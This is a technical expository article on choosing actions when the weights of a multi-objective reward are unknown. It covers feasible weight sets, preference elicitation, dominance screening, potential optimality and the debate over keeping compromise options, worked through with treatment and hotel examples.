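# Acting under unknown reward weights: sets of acceptable actions, dominance screening, robust rules and preference questions

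## Rewards with unknown weights

Decision-making under unknown reward weights deals with choices where several measurable things matter but nobody has settled how much each should count. A traveller choosing a route, for example, cares about time and money. If she knew the exact exchange rate between minutes and dollars, she could find the best route by arithmetic. Usually she has only a rough idea of the rate. An adviser or automated agent can still help her by discarding the routes that lose at every plausible rate, showing her the rest, asking a question that narrows the rate down, or choosing one route by a rule that doesn't require the exact rate. Decision analysts developed much of the theory for single choices. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns behaviour from numerical rewards, work on the same problem for sequences of choices.

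### From rewards to value vectors

The usual model of a sequence of choices is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards.

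Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, get the multi-objective version with a single change: each step yields a list of rewards, one per objective. Each entry measures one *reward feature*, such as speed or safety. The value of a policy π is then a *value vector*,

V^π = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the reward lists at successive steps. When the process stops after a fixed number of steps, a plain undiscounted sum will do.

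Value vectors do not rank policies by themselves, since one policy may be faster and another cheaper. That takes a *weight vector* w = (w₁, …, wₙ), a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The *weighted value* of a policy is

w·V = w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ.

Because this is a plain sum, weighting the totals gives the same number as weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up. So once w is known, the problem is an ordinary MDP that standard algorithms can solve. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019) relies on the same separation between what a policy brings about, which the vector describes, and what that is worth, so one can re-score the policy under any weights.

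The weighted sum is an assumption that does not fit everyone's preferences. In *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) expect that no weighted sum can reproduce the preferences of wind-farm operators, who trade power output against wear on the turbines. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) accept the restriction to weighted sums because such linear rewards are easy to interpret and their geometric method depends on them.

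Some researchers see no need for reward vectors. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number. Roijers and colleagues reply that even if such a number exists in principle, someone has to write it down, and weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Engineers tend to guess a reward, watch the behaviour and adjust the reward. Hayes and colleagues object that this tries only a handful of weightings and lets the engineer decide the trade-off instead of the people it concerns. They cite two studies of a wet clutch that had to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used one hand-built reward and got acceptable control. The second tried several utility functions and found some policies that performed better than those of the first. This is only one engineering task, but it shows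 that acceptable behaviour is weak evidence of good weights.

### A weight needs a unit

Shi and Knox's examples of reward features include trip duration in seconds and trip cost in dollars. Equal weights on those two would mean paying a dollar to save a second, which is probably not what anyone means by calling time and cost "equally important".

Changing the unit of one quantity without adjusting its weight can change which option scores higher. For example, route A takes 30 minutes and costs $12, while route B takes 40 minutes and costs $6. Time and cost count as negative, so a higher score is better. With time in minutes, cost in dollars and weights of (0.5, 0.5), route A scores −0.5×30 − 0.5×12 = −21 and route B scores −23, so A wins. With time in hours and the same weights, route A scores −0.5×0.5 − 0.5×12 = −6.25 and route B scores about −3.33, so B wins. The equal weights value a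 minute at one dollar in the first case and an hour at one dollar in the second. To keep the original trade-off between time and money, the weight on hours has to be 60 times the weight on dollars, which gives weights of roughly (0.984, 0.016).

A change of units does not affect how much gain on one objective makes up for a given loss on another. Keeney (2002) calls this a value trade-off in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*.

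Decision analysts often convert every feature to a score between 0 and 1. If 0 stands for the worst available outcome and 1 for the best, a weight measures the worth of moving from worst to best, so it should grow with the distance between them. If the spread of trip times grows from 10 minutes to 60, the weight on time, relative to cost, should grow sixfold. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments in which people's direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. Trade-off judgements and "swing" weights, where people judge the move from worst to best, did respond, but less than they should have. A bare statement that time matters more than cost is therefore weak evidence about w, even from someone quite sure of it.

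### Where the feasible weight set comes from

The *feasible weight set* W contains every weight vector consistent with what is known so far. At the start, W contains all non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 is a convention that fixes their scale, since multiplying every weight by ten changes no comparison. With two features, W is a line segment, and each point on it is given by w, the weight on the first feature, which lies between 0 and 1. With three features, W is a triangle.

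Information about the weights then rules some of them out. *Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004) covers the kinds of statement people make about importance: rankings, rankings by a margin, ratios, intervals, and comparisons of differences between weights. Each of these is a linear constraint. The table applies the first four to the traveller, with weight w on minutes and 1−w on dollars, and adds two constraints that come from her choices.

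| Information | Constraint | Remaining W |
|---|---|---|
| Time weighs at least as much as cost | w ≥ 1−w | 0.5 to 1 |
| Time weighs at least 0.2 more than cost | w − (1−w) ≥ 0.2 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Time weighs at least twice as much as cost | w ≥ 2(1−w) | 0.667 to 1 |
| The weight on time lies between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.3 ≤ w ≤ 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| She says she prefers route A to route B | 10w ≥ 6(1−w) | 0.375 to 1 |
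| She took route A, and may have erred by up to 1 unit of weighted value | 10w − 6(1−w) ≥ −1 | 0.3125 to 1 |

The fifth row is a pairwise comparison. Route A saves 10 minutes and costs $6 more, so anyone who prefers it must value the 10 minutes at least as much as the $6. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) gives the general rule that choosing path P over path Q implies (φP − φQ)·w ≥ 0, where φP and φQ are the feature totals of the two paths. The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Several answers together restrict the weights to the overlap of several half-spaces, a flat-faced region called a polytope. Comparisons also avoid the problem with units. If the analyst switches from minutes to hours, the feature totals change along with the weights, and the constraint still expresses the same preference.

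Some statements make W non-convex. Salo and Hämäläinen mention the claim that the most important attribute is either cost or quality. With comfort as a third feature and the weights written in the order cost, quality, comfort, both (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) satisfy the claim if ties count. A convex set would also contain the point halfway between them, (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), but that point violates the claim because comfort weighs most. A single ordinary linear program therefore cannot optimize over all of W.

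Observed behaviour can constrain the unknown weights, just as answers to questions can. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, treat the reward of each state–action pair as a separate unknown. Their constraints can come from an expert's prior bounds, replies to questions, or a user's past actions. If a demonstrator's policy is optimal under the true weights, its weighted value is at least that of every other policy, so each comparison with another policy restricts the weights to a half-space.

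Demonstrators make mistakes, though. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator a declared bound ε on how far she falls short of the optimum. For each demonstrator, they keep only the rewards consistent with her bound, then intersect the resulting sets. Their rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state–action pairs, so each reward function is a weight vector with one feature per pair. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and it is certain to shrink the set if her ε is below α/|Z|, where |Z| is the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of her discounted time that she spends on other pairs. If the others covered 100 pairs and she spends half her discounted time on new ones, an ε below 0.005 is enough. This is less strict than it looks, because rewards on this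 scale are tiny on average. If a demonstrator declares a bound that is too low, the method can exclude the true reward. It also can't rule out the useless reward function that gives every pair the same reward, because all behaviour is optimal under it.

How much error to allow is a judgement, and it can greatly affect which weights are accepted. Prasad and colleagues simulated an agent on a two-dimensional map with true weights (0.5, 0.5) and drew 1,000 trajectories from a policy deliberately biased to the left. They then checked which candidate weights, including negative ones, gave policies of similar value to the recorded behaviour. Half the candidates passed with a tolerance of 17 or more on their scale, but only the original weights passed with a tolerance of 1. Computation is also a limit. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), no one can efficiently estimate the set of rewards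 that fit an expert's behaviour when the state space is large, even in MDPs with a convenient linear structure.

Treating each answer as a half-space constraint also means that one wrong answer permanently removes the true weights from W. Salo and Hämäläinen worry about contradictory statements, which can leave W empty. The analyst can ask the person to withdraw statements until the rest agree, though this may discard the ones she was surest of. Alternatively, the analyst can show her beforehand which answers would be consistent with her earlier ones. Shi and Knox avoid contradictions by asking only questions that split the current W, so part of it remains whichever answer she gives. But consistent answers can still be wrong. A careless reply then leaves the true weights outside a nonempty W, and no later contradiction reveals the mistake. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch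 Cutting* (2025) finds that methods that make such cuts without any safeguard against errors are highly vulnerable to false preference data.

### Why the weights are open

Two sets W can look identical on paper and call for different treatment, depending on why the weights are open.

In the simplest case, a correct w exists but is unavailable at planning time. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that balances travel delays against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. The planner doesn't know the price when drawing up plans but can look it up before carrying one out. More often, the weights depend on someone's preferences, which are hard to elicit. Regan and Boutilier give three reasons: people struggle to quantify how strongly they prefer something, large problems need many numbers, and people confuse the immediate reward of a state with the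 value of the states it leads to. In all these cases, a smaller W helps.

The members of a group may not share a single w. For example, farmers downstream of a reservoir want water stored for the irrigation season, while people on its shores want the level kept low enough to prevent flooding. Every point in W may be some member's sincere view, so cutting W based on one member's answers removes the views of members who disagree. Punkka and Salo (2013), in *Preference Programming with incomplete ordinal information*, recommend looser statements about rankings for groups that have trouble agreeing on numbers.

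Preferences also change. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, consider patients whose experience of a treatment changes how they weigh symptoms against side effects. Even a truthful answer from the first appointment may then be out of date by the second.

Finally, the options may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If Lisbon and Barcelona were equally good holiday destinations, a small discount on one would decide the matter, but it need not if they are incommensurable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that behavioural data rarely distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty, since a person who picks Lisbon leaves the same record in each case. When options are incommensurable, W describes a range of defensible weightings with no single true one,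 so the answers to further questions may reveal no underlying weighting.

### Advisers and agents

Lizotte and Laber design a decision support algorithm that produces options for a clinician and patient to choose from. An adviser of this kind can return several options without narrowing them to one. In what Roijers and colleagues call the decision support scenario, the user picks a policy from the set according to her own preferences and never states the weights w.

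An autonomous agent does not have that option. Given W, it has to choose one action at every step, even if that action is to wait or ask a question. A W that is narrow enough for an adviser can therefore be far too wide for an agent.

### Five actions

Lizotte and Laber illustrate their method with four actions at the last decision point, where an action's value vector is just its expected reward because nothing follows: a1 = (1, 9), a2 = (9, 1), a3 = (4.9, 4.9) and a4 = (4.6, 4.6). This section adds a fifth action, a5 = (0.5, 8.5). If the first feature represents freedom from side effects and the second represents efficacy, then a1 is a powerful drug with terrible side effects, a2 is a gentle drug that does little, and a3 is moderately good on both counts.

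Let w be the weight on the first feature, with the units fixed as given. Each action's weighted value is a straight line in w.

| Action | Value vector | Weighted value | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 9) | 9 − 8w | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| a2 | (9, 1) | 1 + 8w | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| a3 | (4.9, 4.9) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| a4 | (4.6, 4.6) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| a5 | (0.5, 8.5) | 8.5 − 8w | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

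Before the patient says anything, W is the whole interval from 0 to 1. If she says she prefers a3 to a1, then 4.9 ≥ 9 − 8w, so w is at least 0.5125. This rules out a little more than half of the interval.

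## Removing options that are worse under every weight

We can remove two of the five treatments before the patient says anything about her priorities. Treatment a3 = (4.9, 4.9) beats a4 = (4.6, 4.6) on both features, and a1 = (1, 9) beats a5 = (0.5, 8.5) on both. No matter how she weighs side effects against efficacy, she has no reason to pick a4 while a3 is available, or a5 while a1 is. This screening only requires comparing options in pairs, but there are several ways to compare them, and they don't all remove the same options.

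### Pareto, weighted and interval dominance

Let a and b be the value vectors of two options.

*Pareto dominance* ignores weights. Option a Pareto-dominates b if a is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one.

Option a *dominates* option b *over W*, the set of feasible weights, if w·a ≥ w·b for every w in W and w·a > w·b for at least one. An option is *undominated* if no other single option dominates it.

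*Interval dominance* first gives each option a range, from its lowest weighted value over W to its highest. Option a interval-dominates b if a's lowest value exceeds b's highest:

min over W of w·a > max over W of w·b.

When W contains every non-negative weight vector, dominance over W is the same as Pareto dominance. If a is at least as good as b on every feature, no weights in W can put b ahead. Conversely, if a dominates b over W, then a must be at least as good as b on each feature, because W includes the vector that puts all the weight on that feature.

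Dominance over W can remove more options when W is smaller. *Minimality and comparison of sets of multi-attribute vectors* (Toffano and Wilson, 2022) gives the example of five Paris hotels, scored for location and cleanliness as (11, 1), (10, 4), (7, 5), (6, 6) and (4, 7). No hotel Pareto-dominates another, because each hotel with a better location is less clean. A traveller then says she prefers the (10, 4) hotel to one in Lisbon that scores (11, 2). She would give up one point of location for two points of cleanliness, so her weight on location is at most 2/3. Over this smaller W, (10, 4) dominates (11, 1), since it gives up the same point of location for three points of cleanliness. Interval dominance removes none of the five, because their ranges of weighted scores overlap.

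Pareto dominance carries over to a smaller W unless that W gives zero weight to every feature on which a is better, in which case the two options tie.

Dominance over W removes every option that interval dominance removes. If a's lowest value exceeds b's highest, then for any w in W, w·a is at least a's lowest value and w·b is at most b's highest, so a has the higher value at every weight. Dominance over W can also remove options that interval dominance keeps, as the treatments example shows when W is the whole interval from 0 to 1.

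| Treatment | Lowest value | Highest value | Interval dominance | Dominance over W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 9 | stays | stays |
| a2 | 1 | 9 | stays | stays |
| a3 | 4.9 | 4.9 | stays | stays |
| a4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | a3 removes it | a3 removes it |
| a5 | 0.5 | 8.5 | stays | a1 removes it |

Interval dominance would remove a5 only if another treatment's lowest score were above 8.5, a5's highest score. No treatment has a lowest score above 4.9 (a3's), so a5 stays. But a5 scores 0.5 less than a1 at every weight, since (9 − 8w) − (8.5 − 8w) = 0.5.

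### Both options face the same weight

Interval dominance fails to remove a5 because it compares a1 at its worst (w = 1, where only side effects matter) with a5 at its best (w = 0, where only efficacy matters), and no patient has both weights at once. Dominance over W subtracts the two values at the same w before finding the worst case, so the 8w cancels.

Comparing two options by their ranges of value loses no information when the uncertainty about one is separate from the uncertainty about the other. *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis* (Pape, 2020) considers workshops where a group has settled the weights but its members give the options different scores. If one option's true score could be at the bottom of its range while the other's is at the top, the first option's smallest possible lead is its lowest value minus the other's highest value.

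Even there, the two options' scores may rise and fall together. Suppose a harsh assessor gives two options 40 and 30, and a generous one gives them 80 and 70. The ranges, 40 to 80 and 30 to 70, overlap heavily, although both assessors score the first option higher. To recover this information, Pape adds a constraint that the first option scores at least as high as the second whenever all participants rank them that way.

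### Testing a pair of options

Suppose that everything known about the weights takes the form of linear constraints, so W is a polytope. A linear program, the standard problem of optimizing a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, can then test for dominance:

minimize w·(a − b)

subject to w ≥ 0, w₁ + … + wₙ = 1 and Gw ≥ h,

where each row of Gw ≥ h is one statement about the weights. The minimum is a's smallest lead over b. If it is negative, b is better at some feasible weight and a does not dominate it. If it is positive, a is ahead everywhere. If it is exactly zero, the analyst also needs a's largest lead: a dominates b if that is positive, and otherwise the two tie at every weight in W.

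Checking only the corners of W also works. Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of the corners, so a's lead at any w is the same average of its leads at the corners. If a is not behind at any corner, it is not behind anywhere in W. Toffano and Wilson therefore discard b when a is at least level at every corner and ahead at one or more. For the treatments, the corners are w = 0 and w = 1. Treatment a1 leads a5 by 0.5 at both, so it also leads by 0.5 at every weight in between.

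The set of possible weights also has few corners when the full ranking of the weights is known. With three features and w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃, the corners are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). So a dominates b if a scores at least as high as b on the first feature, on the sum of the first two and on the sum of all three, and higher on at least one of these. For example, (6, 2, 5) dominates (5, 3, 4) despite being worse on the second feature, because its sums are 6, 8 and 13, compared with 5, 8 and 12.

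"More important" can also mean something stronger than "has a larger weight". *Qualitative Decision Methods for Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (Agrawal, 2015) describes a dominance test that uses an order of importance without any weights. One option dominates another if it is better on some feature and no worse on any other, except possibly on features less important than that one. The test suits features graded only in words, such as "expensive" and "very expensive", but it lets a tiny gain on an important feature outweigh any loss on a less important one. Suppose location matters more than cleanliness, and two hotels score (5.1, 0) and (5, 9) on those features. The first hotel dominates under Agrawal's test, but not under w₁ ≥ w₂, because equal weights give it 2.55 and the second hotel 7. If a person meant only that w₁ ≥ w₂, applying Agrawal's test can discard good options.

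Some sets W have many corners. For example, if ten features have weights that sum to 1 and each weight is between 0.05 and 0.15, every corner has five weights at 0.15 and five at 0.05, so there are 252 corners. A linear program avoids having to list them.

A non-convex W, such as one where either cost or quality must weigh most, causes less trouble here than in optimization generally. Toffano and Wilson prove that two weight sets with the same convex hull give the same pairwise comparisons, so if W consists of several polytopes, the analyst can check the corners of each.

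Comparing N options takes one linear program for each ordered pair, or N(N − 1) in total, which is 20 for the five treatments and 9,900 for 100 options. Ties need no extra programs, since a's largest lead over b is b's smallest lead over a with the sign reversed. The number of steps in the corner method is proportional to N² times the number of corners times the number of features. Interval dominance needs only 2N programs, or 200 for 100 options, so it can be a quick first pass. The saving matters little at this size, since Toffano and Wilson filtered 100 random options with five features and three stated preferences in 0.3 seconds on average.

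Dominated options can be removed in any order, because dominance is transitive and, in a finite list, at least one surviving option dominates each discarded one. Screening therefore doesn't change the best value available at any weight in W. Some surviving options may still never be the best choice. For example, no single option dominates a3, but at every weight either a1 or a2 beats it. Finding such options requires testing whether each one is best at some weight.

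### Where the method comes from

Decision analysts developed these tests for problems where people could say something about the weights but could not give exact numbers. Kirkwood and Sarin (1985), in *Ranking with Partial Information*, derived conditions under which partial information about the weights is enough to rank a pair of options. Their algorithm combines these pairwise results into a partial ranking of all the options, and they used it to evaluate materials for containing nuclear waste.

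Hazen's *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* (1986) separates dominance from the questions of whether a person's statements are consistent with one another and whether an option is best under some utility function that fits those statements. It covers utilities that multiply across features as well as weighted sums. Pape cites Hazen for a slightly looser version of the range test above, which allows a's lowest value to equal b's highest as long as a's highest value is greater than b's. *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) gives conditions for checking dominance when the weights satisfy arbitrary linear constraints.

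The theory of imprecise probability has nearly the same test. Its unknown quantities are the probabilities of the states of the world. A set of probability vectors replaces W, and an act's payoff in each state replaces a feature score. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty*, define one act as dominating another if its expected payoff is strictly higher under every probability vector in the set. An act is *maximal* if no other act dominates it, and the rule that keeps all maximal acts is called *maximality*.

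The strict inequality makes maximality slightly more cautious than dominance over W. One example has six acts and three states, and the third state's probability is at most 0.3 and no higher than the first state's. The third act has rewards (10, 4, 8) and the first has (6, 4, 2). The third act is better in two states and equal in the other, so it dominates the first by the definition used for W. But the two acts tie if the second state is certain, which the set of probabilities allows, so the third act does not remove the first under maximality. The sixth act, with rewards (7, 8, 2), does remove the first because its expected reward is higher under every allowed probability vector.

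Only the third and sixth acts in this example are maximal when we compare differences in expected payoff. Interval dominance, which compares ranges of expected payoff, would remove none of the six, because every act can reach at least 6 under some probability vector in the set and the highest guaranteed expected payoff is the sixth act's 5.5.

Using a set of weightings also has theoretical support. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, show that a set of expected utilities can represent any preferences that satisfy their axioms, which allow some pairs of options to be unranked. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, argues that any decision rule that respects weak and stochastic dominance should count as rational. On that view, a rational chooser must avoid dominated options but may use various rules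 to choose among the rest.

### How many options survive

How much a screen removes depends heavily on the number of features. We can calculate the average number of options that survive Pareto dominance if features vary independently across options and there are no ties. If N options with two features are sorted from best to worst on the first, the kth option survives only if it is the best of the first k on the second, which has probability 1/k. The expected number of survivors is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, or about 5.2 for 100 options. Repeating the argument for each further feature gives about 14 survivors with three features, 44 with five and 82 with eight.

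Toffano and Wilson counted survivors in computer experiments with 100 random options. They also generated random preferences, each stating that so many units of one feature plus so many of a second are worth at least a given amount of a third. With five features, the average number of undominated options fell as they added preferences:

| Stated preferences | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
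| Options left out of 100 | 44 | 29 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 10 |

The first three preferences removed about 15 options, and the last three removed about one. With three preferences, the average number of surviving options rose from 8 with three features to 67 with eight. These figures are probably somewhat off for random problems in general, because Toffano and Wilson averaged only over problems that their quick preliminary checks did not settle. A separate run with five features and three preferences left 24 options, compared with 29 in the table.

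Real lists of options can be harder to shorten than random ones. Sellers tend to charge more for better products, so options that score well on price often score badly on quality. In the extreme case where every option has the same total score across its features, no option can Pareto-dominate another, however long the list. Nakharutai and colleagues warn that maximality can also return every option, which is little help to someone who has a large list or must run costly checks on each remaining option.

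### When screening removes the right option

A mistaken answer can permanently rule out a better treatment. Suppose the patient says she prefers a3 to a1, which implies that w is at least 0.5125. At that weight, a2 scores 5.1 while a1 and a3 both score 4.9, and a2's lead grows as w rises. The screen therefore removes every treatment except a2, even though nobody asked her about a2. If she misread the question and her true weight is 0.3, a1 is worth 6.6 to her and a2 only 3.4. Further questions can't restore a1, because each answer can only shrink W, and a2 scores higher than a1 everywhere in the smaller set.

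Removing a4 and a5 is safer because both are Pareto dominated, so no mistake about W can make either of them the best option. It makes sense to keep a separate list of the options removed only because of a person's answers, along with the answers that removed them. If she later withdraws an answer, the analyst can rebuild W without it and run the comparisons again. The analyst can also show her which options an answer would remove before she confirms it. In this case, she might notice that something is wrong when she sees that a1 would be removed.

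Pareto dominance depends on having the right list of features. If a1 is an injection and a5 is a pill, a patient who hates needles may reasonably want a5. Leaving out a feature amounts to giving it a weight of zero, which here would have removed the best treatment for her before she had answered any questions. Removing a5 is also justified only while a1 remains available. If a1 turns out to interact badly with another drug she takes, a5 should return to the list. At w = 0.1, for example, a5 scores 7.7, well above a3's 4.9 and a2's 1.8.

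Errors in the value vectors are another danger, since most feature scores are estimates. The test can allow for these errors if the analyst can put a range around each score. Because weights are non-negative, the worst case for a is its lowest score on every feature, and the best case for b is its highest. The analyst then runs the same linear program on those two vectors.

If each score could be off by up to 0.2, a1 could be as low as (0.8, 8.8) and a5 as high as (0.7, 8.7), so a5 is still worse on both scores and can be removed. But a3 could be as low as (4.7, 4.7) and a4 as high as (4.8, 4.8), so a4 has to stay. With errors of up to 0.3, both a4 and a5 stay. Allowing for error prevents wrong removals only if the ranges contain the true scores, and it leaves a longer list of actions.

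*Quasi-dominance* shortens the list by tolerating a small loss. Option a quasi-dominates b with tolerance ε if

w·a ≥ w·b − ε for every w in W.

The tolerance is in units of weighted value, so someone has to judge how large a loss is negligible. Suppose the patient's answers had instead narrowed w to between 0.48 and 0.52. Then a1 and a2 each score between 4.84 and 5.16, and a3 scores 4.9. None of the three dominates another. But with a tolerance of 0.1, a1 quasi-dominates a3, because it is never more than 0.06 behind. Removing a3 leaves the patient with two treatments to consider.

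Unlike under ordinary dominance, two options can quasi-dominate each other. With a tolerance of 0.35, each of a1, a2 and a3 quasi-dominates the other two, so removing every quasi-dominated option at once would leave nothing. Removing options one at a time always leaves at least one, but small losses can then add up. With a tolerance of 0.3, we can remove a2 because a3 is never more than 0.26 behind it, and then remove a3 because a1 quasi-dominates it. The remaining option, a1, is 0.32 behind a2 when w = 0.52, which is more than the 0.3 the patient agreed to lose.

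To stay within the tolerance, the analyst should discard an option only if some option on the final list quasi-dominates it. With a tolerance of 0.3, a final list containing only a3 meets this condition, because a3 is never more than 0.26 worse than a1 or a2.

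## Options that are best under at least one weight

Treatment a3 = (4.9, 4.9) is undominated but never the best choice. Treatment a1 = (1, 9) scores higher when w, the weight on freedom from side effects, is below 0.5125, and a2 = (9, 1) scores higher when w is above 0.4875.

An option is *potentially optimal* if it scores at least as high as every other option under at least one weight vector in W. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed the same test for imprecise probabilities, calling an act *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected payoff under at least one probability vector in the set.

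The pairwise test is easier to pass because the weight can change from one rival to the next. a3 passes against a1 at w = 0.52 and against a2 at w = 0.48. To be potentially optimal, it would have to pass against both at the same weight.

### One linear program per option

To test option a, look for the weight at which it does best against its strongest rival:

maximize δ

subject to w·a − w·b ≥ δ for every other option b, with w in W.

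Regan and Boutilier use this program in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* to prune a finite list of policies. A positive maximum means a is the only best option at some weight. A negative maximum means a scores below some other option at every weight, so it can be pruned. For a3, the maximum δ is −0.1, at w = 0.5, where a1 and a2 both score 5.

If the maximum is exactly zero, the option can only tie for best. That is usually a reason to keep it, but a dominated option can also tie. For example, a treatment scoring (9, 0.5) would tie with a2 at w = 1, where efficacy has zero weight, so it would be potentially optimal even though a2 dominates it. Running the dominance test first catches such cases.

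A list of 100 options needs only 100 of these programs, compared with 9,900 for the pairwise test, though each contains 99 comparisons. Checking only the corners of W is no longer enough. A treatment scoring (5.5, 5.5) would be the best choice for any w between 0.4375 and 0.5625, yet at each corner another treatment scores 9. If W consists of several separate pieces, the analyst has to run the program on each piece, because an option could be best only at weights that are in the convex hull of the pieces but not in W.

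Options that are not best under any weight can all be removed at once, because the highest available score at each weight stays the same. But whether an option is best under some weight depends on which other options are available. If a2 went out of stock, a3 would be the best treatment for every w above 0.5125.

A moderate option can be the best choice under some weights. Nakharutai and colleagues give an example with five acts that pay (6, 3, 1), (2, 7, 4), (5, 1, 8), (5, 4, 3) and (1, 2, 6) in three possible states of the world. The fourth act is not the best in any state, but it has the highest expected payoff, 4.25, when the states have probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, which their set of probabilities allows. Treatment a3 is also a compromise, but its scores are slightly too low for it to be best at any weight. If it scored (5.1, 5.1), it would be the best choice for w between 0.4875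 and 0.5125.

### Should the moderate treatment stay?

Levi's rule rejects a3. Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley adopted for imprecise probabilities and the economist Amartya Sen defended for incomplete preferences, keeps it. The case for rejecting a3 has three premises:

1. Some weight vector in W is the right one for this patient.
2. The worth of a treatment to her is its weighted value.
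3. She should not choose a treatment if she knows that another one on the list is better.

From the first two premises, it follows that either a1 or a2 is better for her than a3. The third then rules a3 out.

A defender of maximality can accept the first two premises and reject the third. The patient knows that one of the two extreme drugs is better than a3, but she doesn't know which. Swapping a3 for a1 gains her 4.1 if w is 0 and loses her 3.9 if w is 1. Swapping it for a2 carries the same risk, with the values of w reversed. Neither swap is sure to help her, so it is hard to see why she must make one.

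If she tosses a fair coin between a1 and a2, her expected scores are (5, 5), which beat a3 by 0.1 at every weight. Any lottery between a1 and a2 that gives a1 a probability between 0.4875 and 0.5125 also beats a3 on both features. By linear programming duality, whenever W is a polytope and an option trails the best option at every weight, some lottery over the other options beats it at every weight by at least the shortfall that the program reports. If lotteries are allowed as options, a3 is therefore dominated in the ordinary sense, and maximality removes it too.

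Roijers and colleagues say that flipping a coin to decide someone's clinical treatment may be inappropriate, and Hayes and colleagues expect patients to object to it.

The patient also never receives (5, 5), only (1, 9) or (9, 1), depending on the coin. Hayes and colleagues distinguish between applying a person's utility function to average results and averaging the utility of the individual results. Suppose the patient cares only about the worse of her two scores. By the first calculation, the lottery is worth 5 to her and a3 is worth 4.9. By the second, the lottery is worth 1, because her worse score is 1 however the coin lands. Hayes and colleagues recommend the second calculation for medical treatment, because each patient lives with her own outcome.

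This objection works only if the second premise is false. Under a weighted sum, both calculations give the lottery a value of 5. A patient who accepts the weighted sum and still refuses the lottery must object to leaving her treatment to chance.

The second premise is strong, because a weighted sum treats an improvement from 1 to 2 as worth as much as one from 8 to 9. Many people would care more about escaping terrible side effects than about making mild ones milder. For example, if a patient's utility is the sum of the square roots of her two scores, then a1 and a2 are each worth 1 + 3 = 4 to her, so the coin toss between them is also worth 4, while a3 is worth about 4.43. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with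 different interests, even if no prices would make it the most profitable.

Lizotte and Laber reject the second premise for clinical decisions. They call screening by weighted sums "overly eager to eliminate actions" and argue that when options differ as much in kind as a1, a2 and a3, a system should suggest all three and let the decision-maker choose. They assume only that more of a feature is never worse, in which case the Pareto-undominated options are exactly those that are best for some utility function, linear or not. One can therefore agree with Levi that an option must be best under some admissible preference and still keep a3, by also admitting non-linear utility functions.

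For a single patient, the case for keeping a3 looks stronger, because removing it is justified only if preferences are linear in these particular scores and the scores are accurate. If every score could be off by slightly more than 0.05, a3 might be the best treatment at w = 0.5. The case for removing an option like a3 is much better when the features are quantities of goods that will be sold at market prices, because revenue is a weighted sum of those quantities.

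Before recommending a3 as the moderate choice, a clinician should check how its results vary between patients, because its scores are averages too. A drug that gives half of patients (8.8, 1) and the other half (1, 8.8) also averages (4.9, 4.9), but is no more moderate for any one patient than the coin toss.

### From actions to policies

When a choice comes up repeatedly, an agent can alternate between actions instead of flipping a coin. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example by White (1982) with one state and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) each time. If the agent must always repeat the same action, neither of the first two Pareto-dominates the third. But alternating between the first two beats the third on both features if the discount factor is above 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, alternating earns a discounted total of about (15.8, 14.2), compared with (10,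 10) for the third action.

Testing every policy is rarely possible. A problem with ten states and five actions has nearly ten million deterministic policies. Researchers instead look for a *convex coverage set*, a set of potentially optimal policies that includes at least one best policy for every weight vector. Among the treatments, {a1, a2} is such a set, since a1 is best up to w = 0.5 and a2 is best from there on. Every lottery between a1 and a2 is also potentially optimal, because it ties with both at w = 0.5. There are infinitely many such lotteries, but a coverage set can omit them all. Hayes and colleagues note that with finitely many states and actions, a finite convex coverage set always exists, even when policies can be random.

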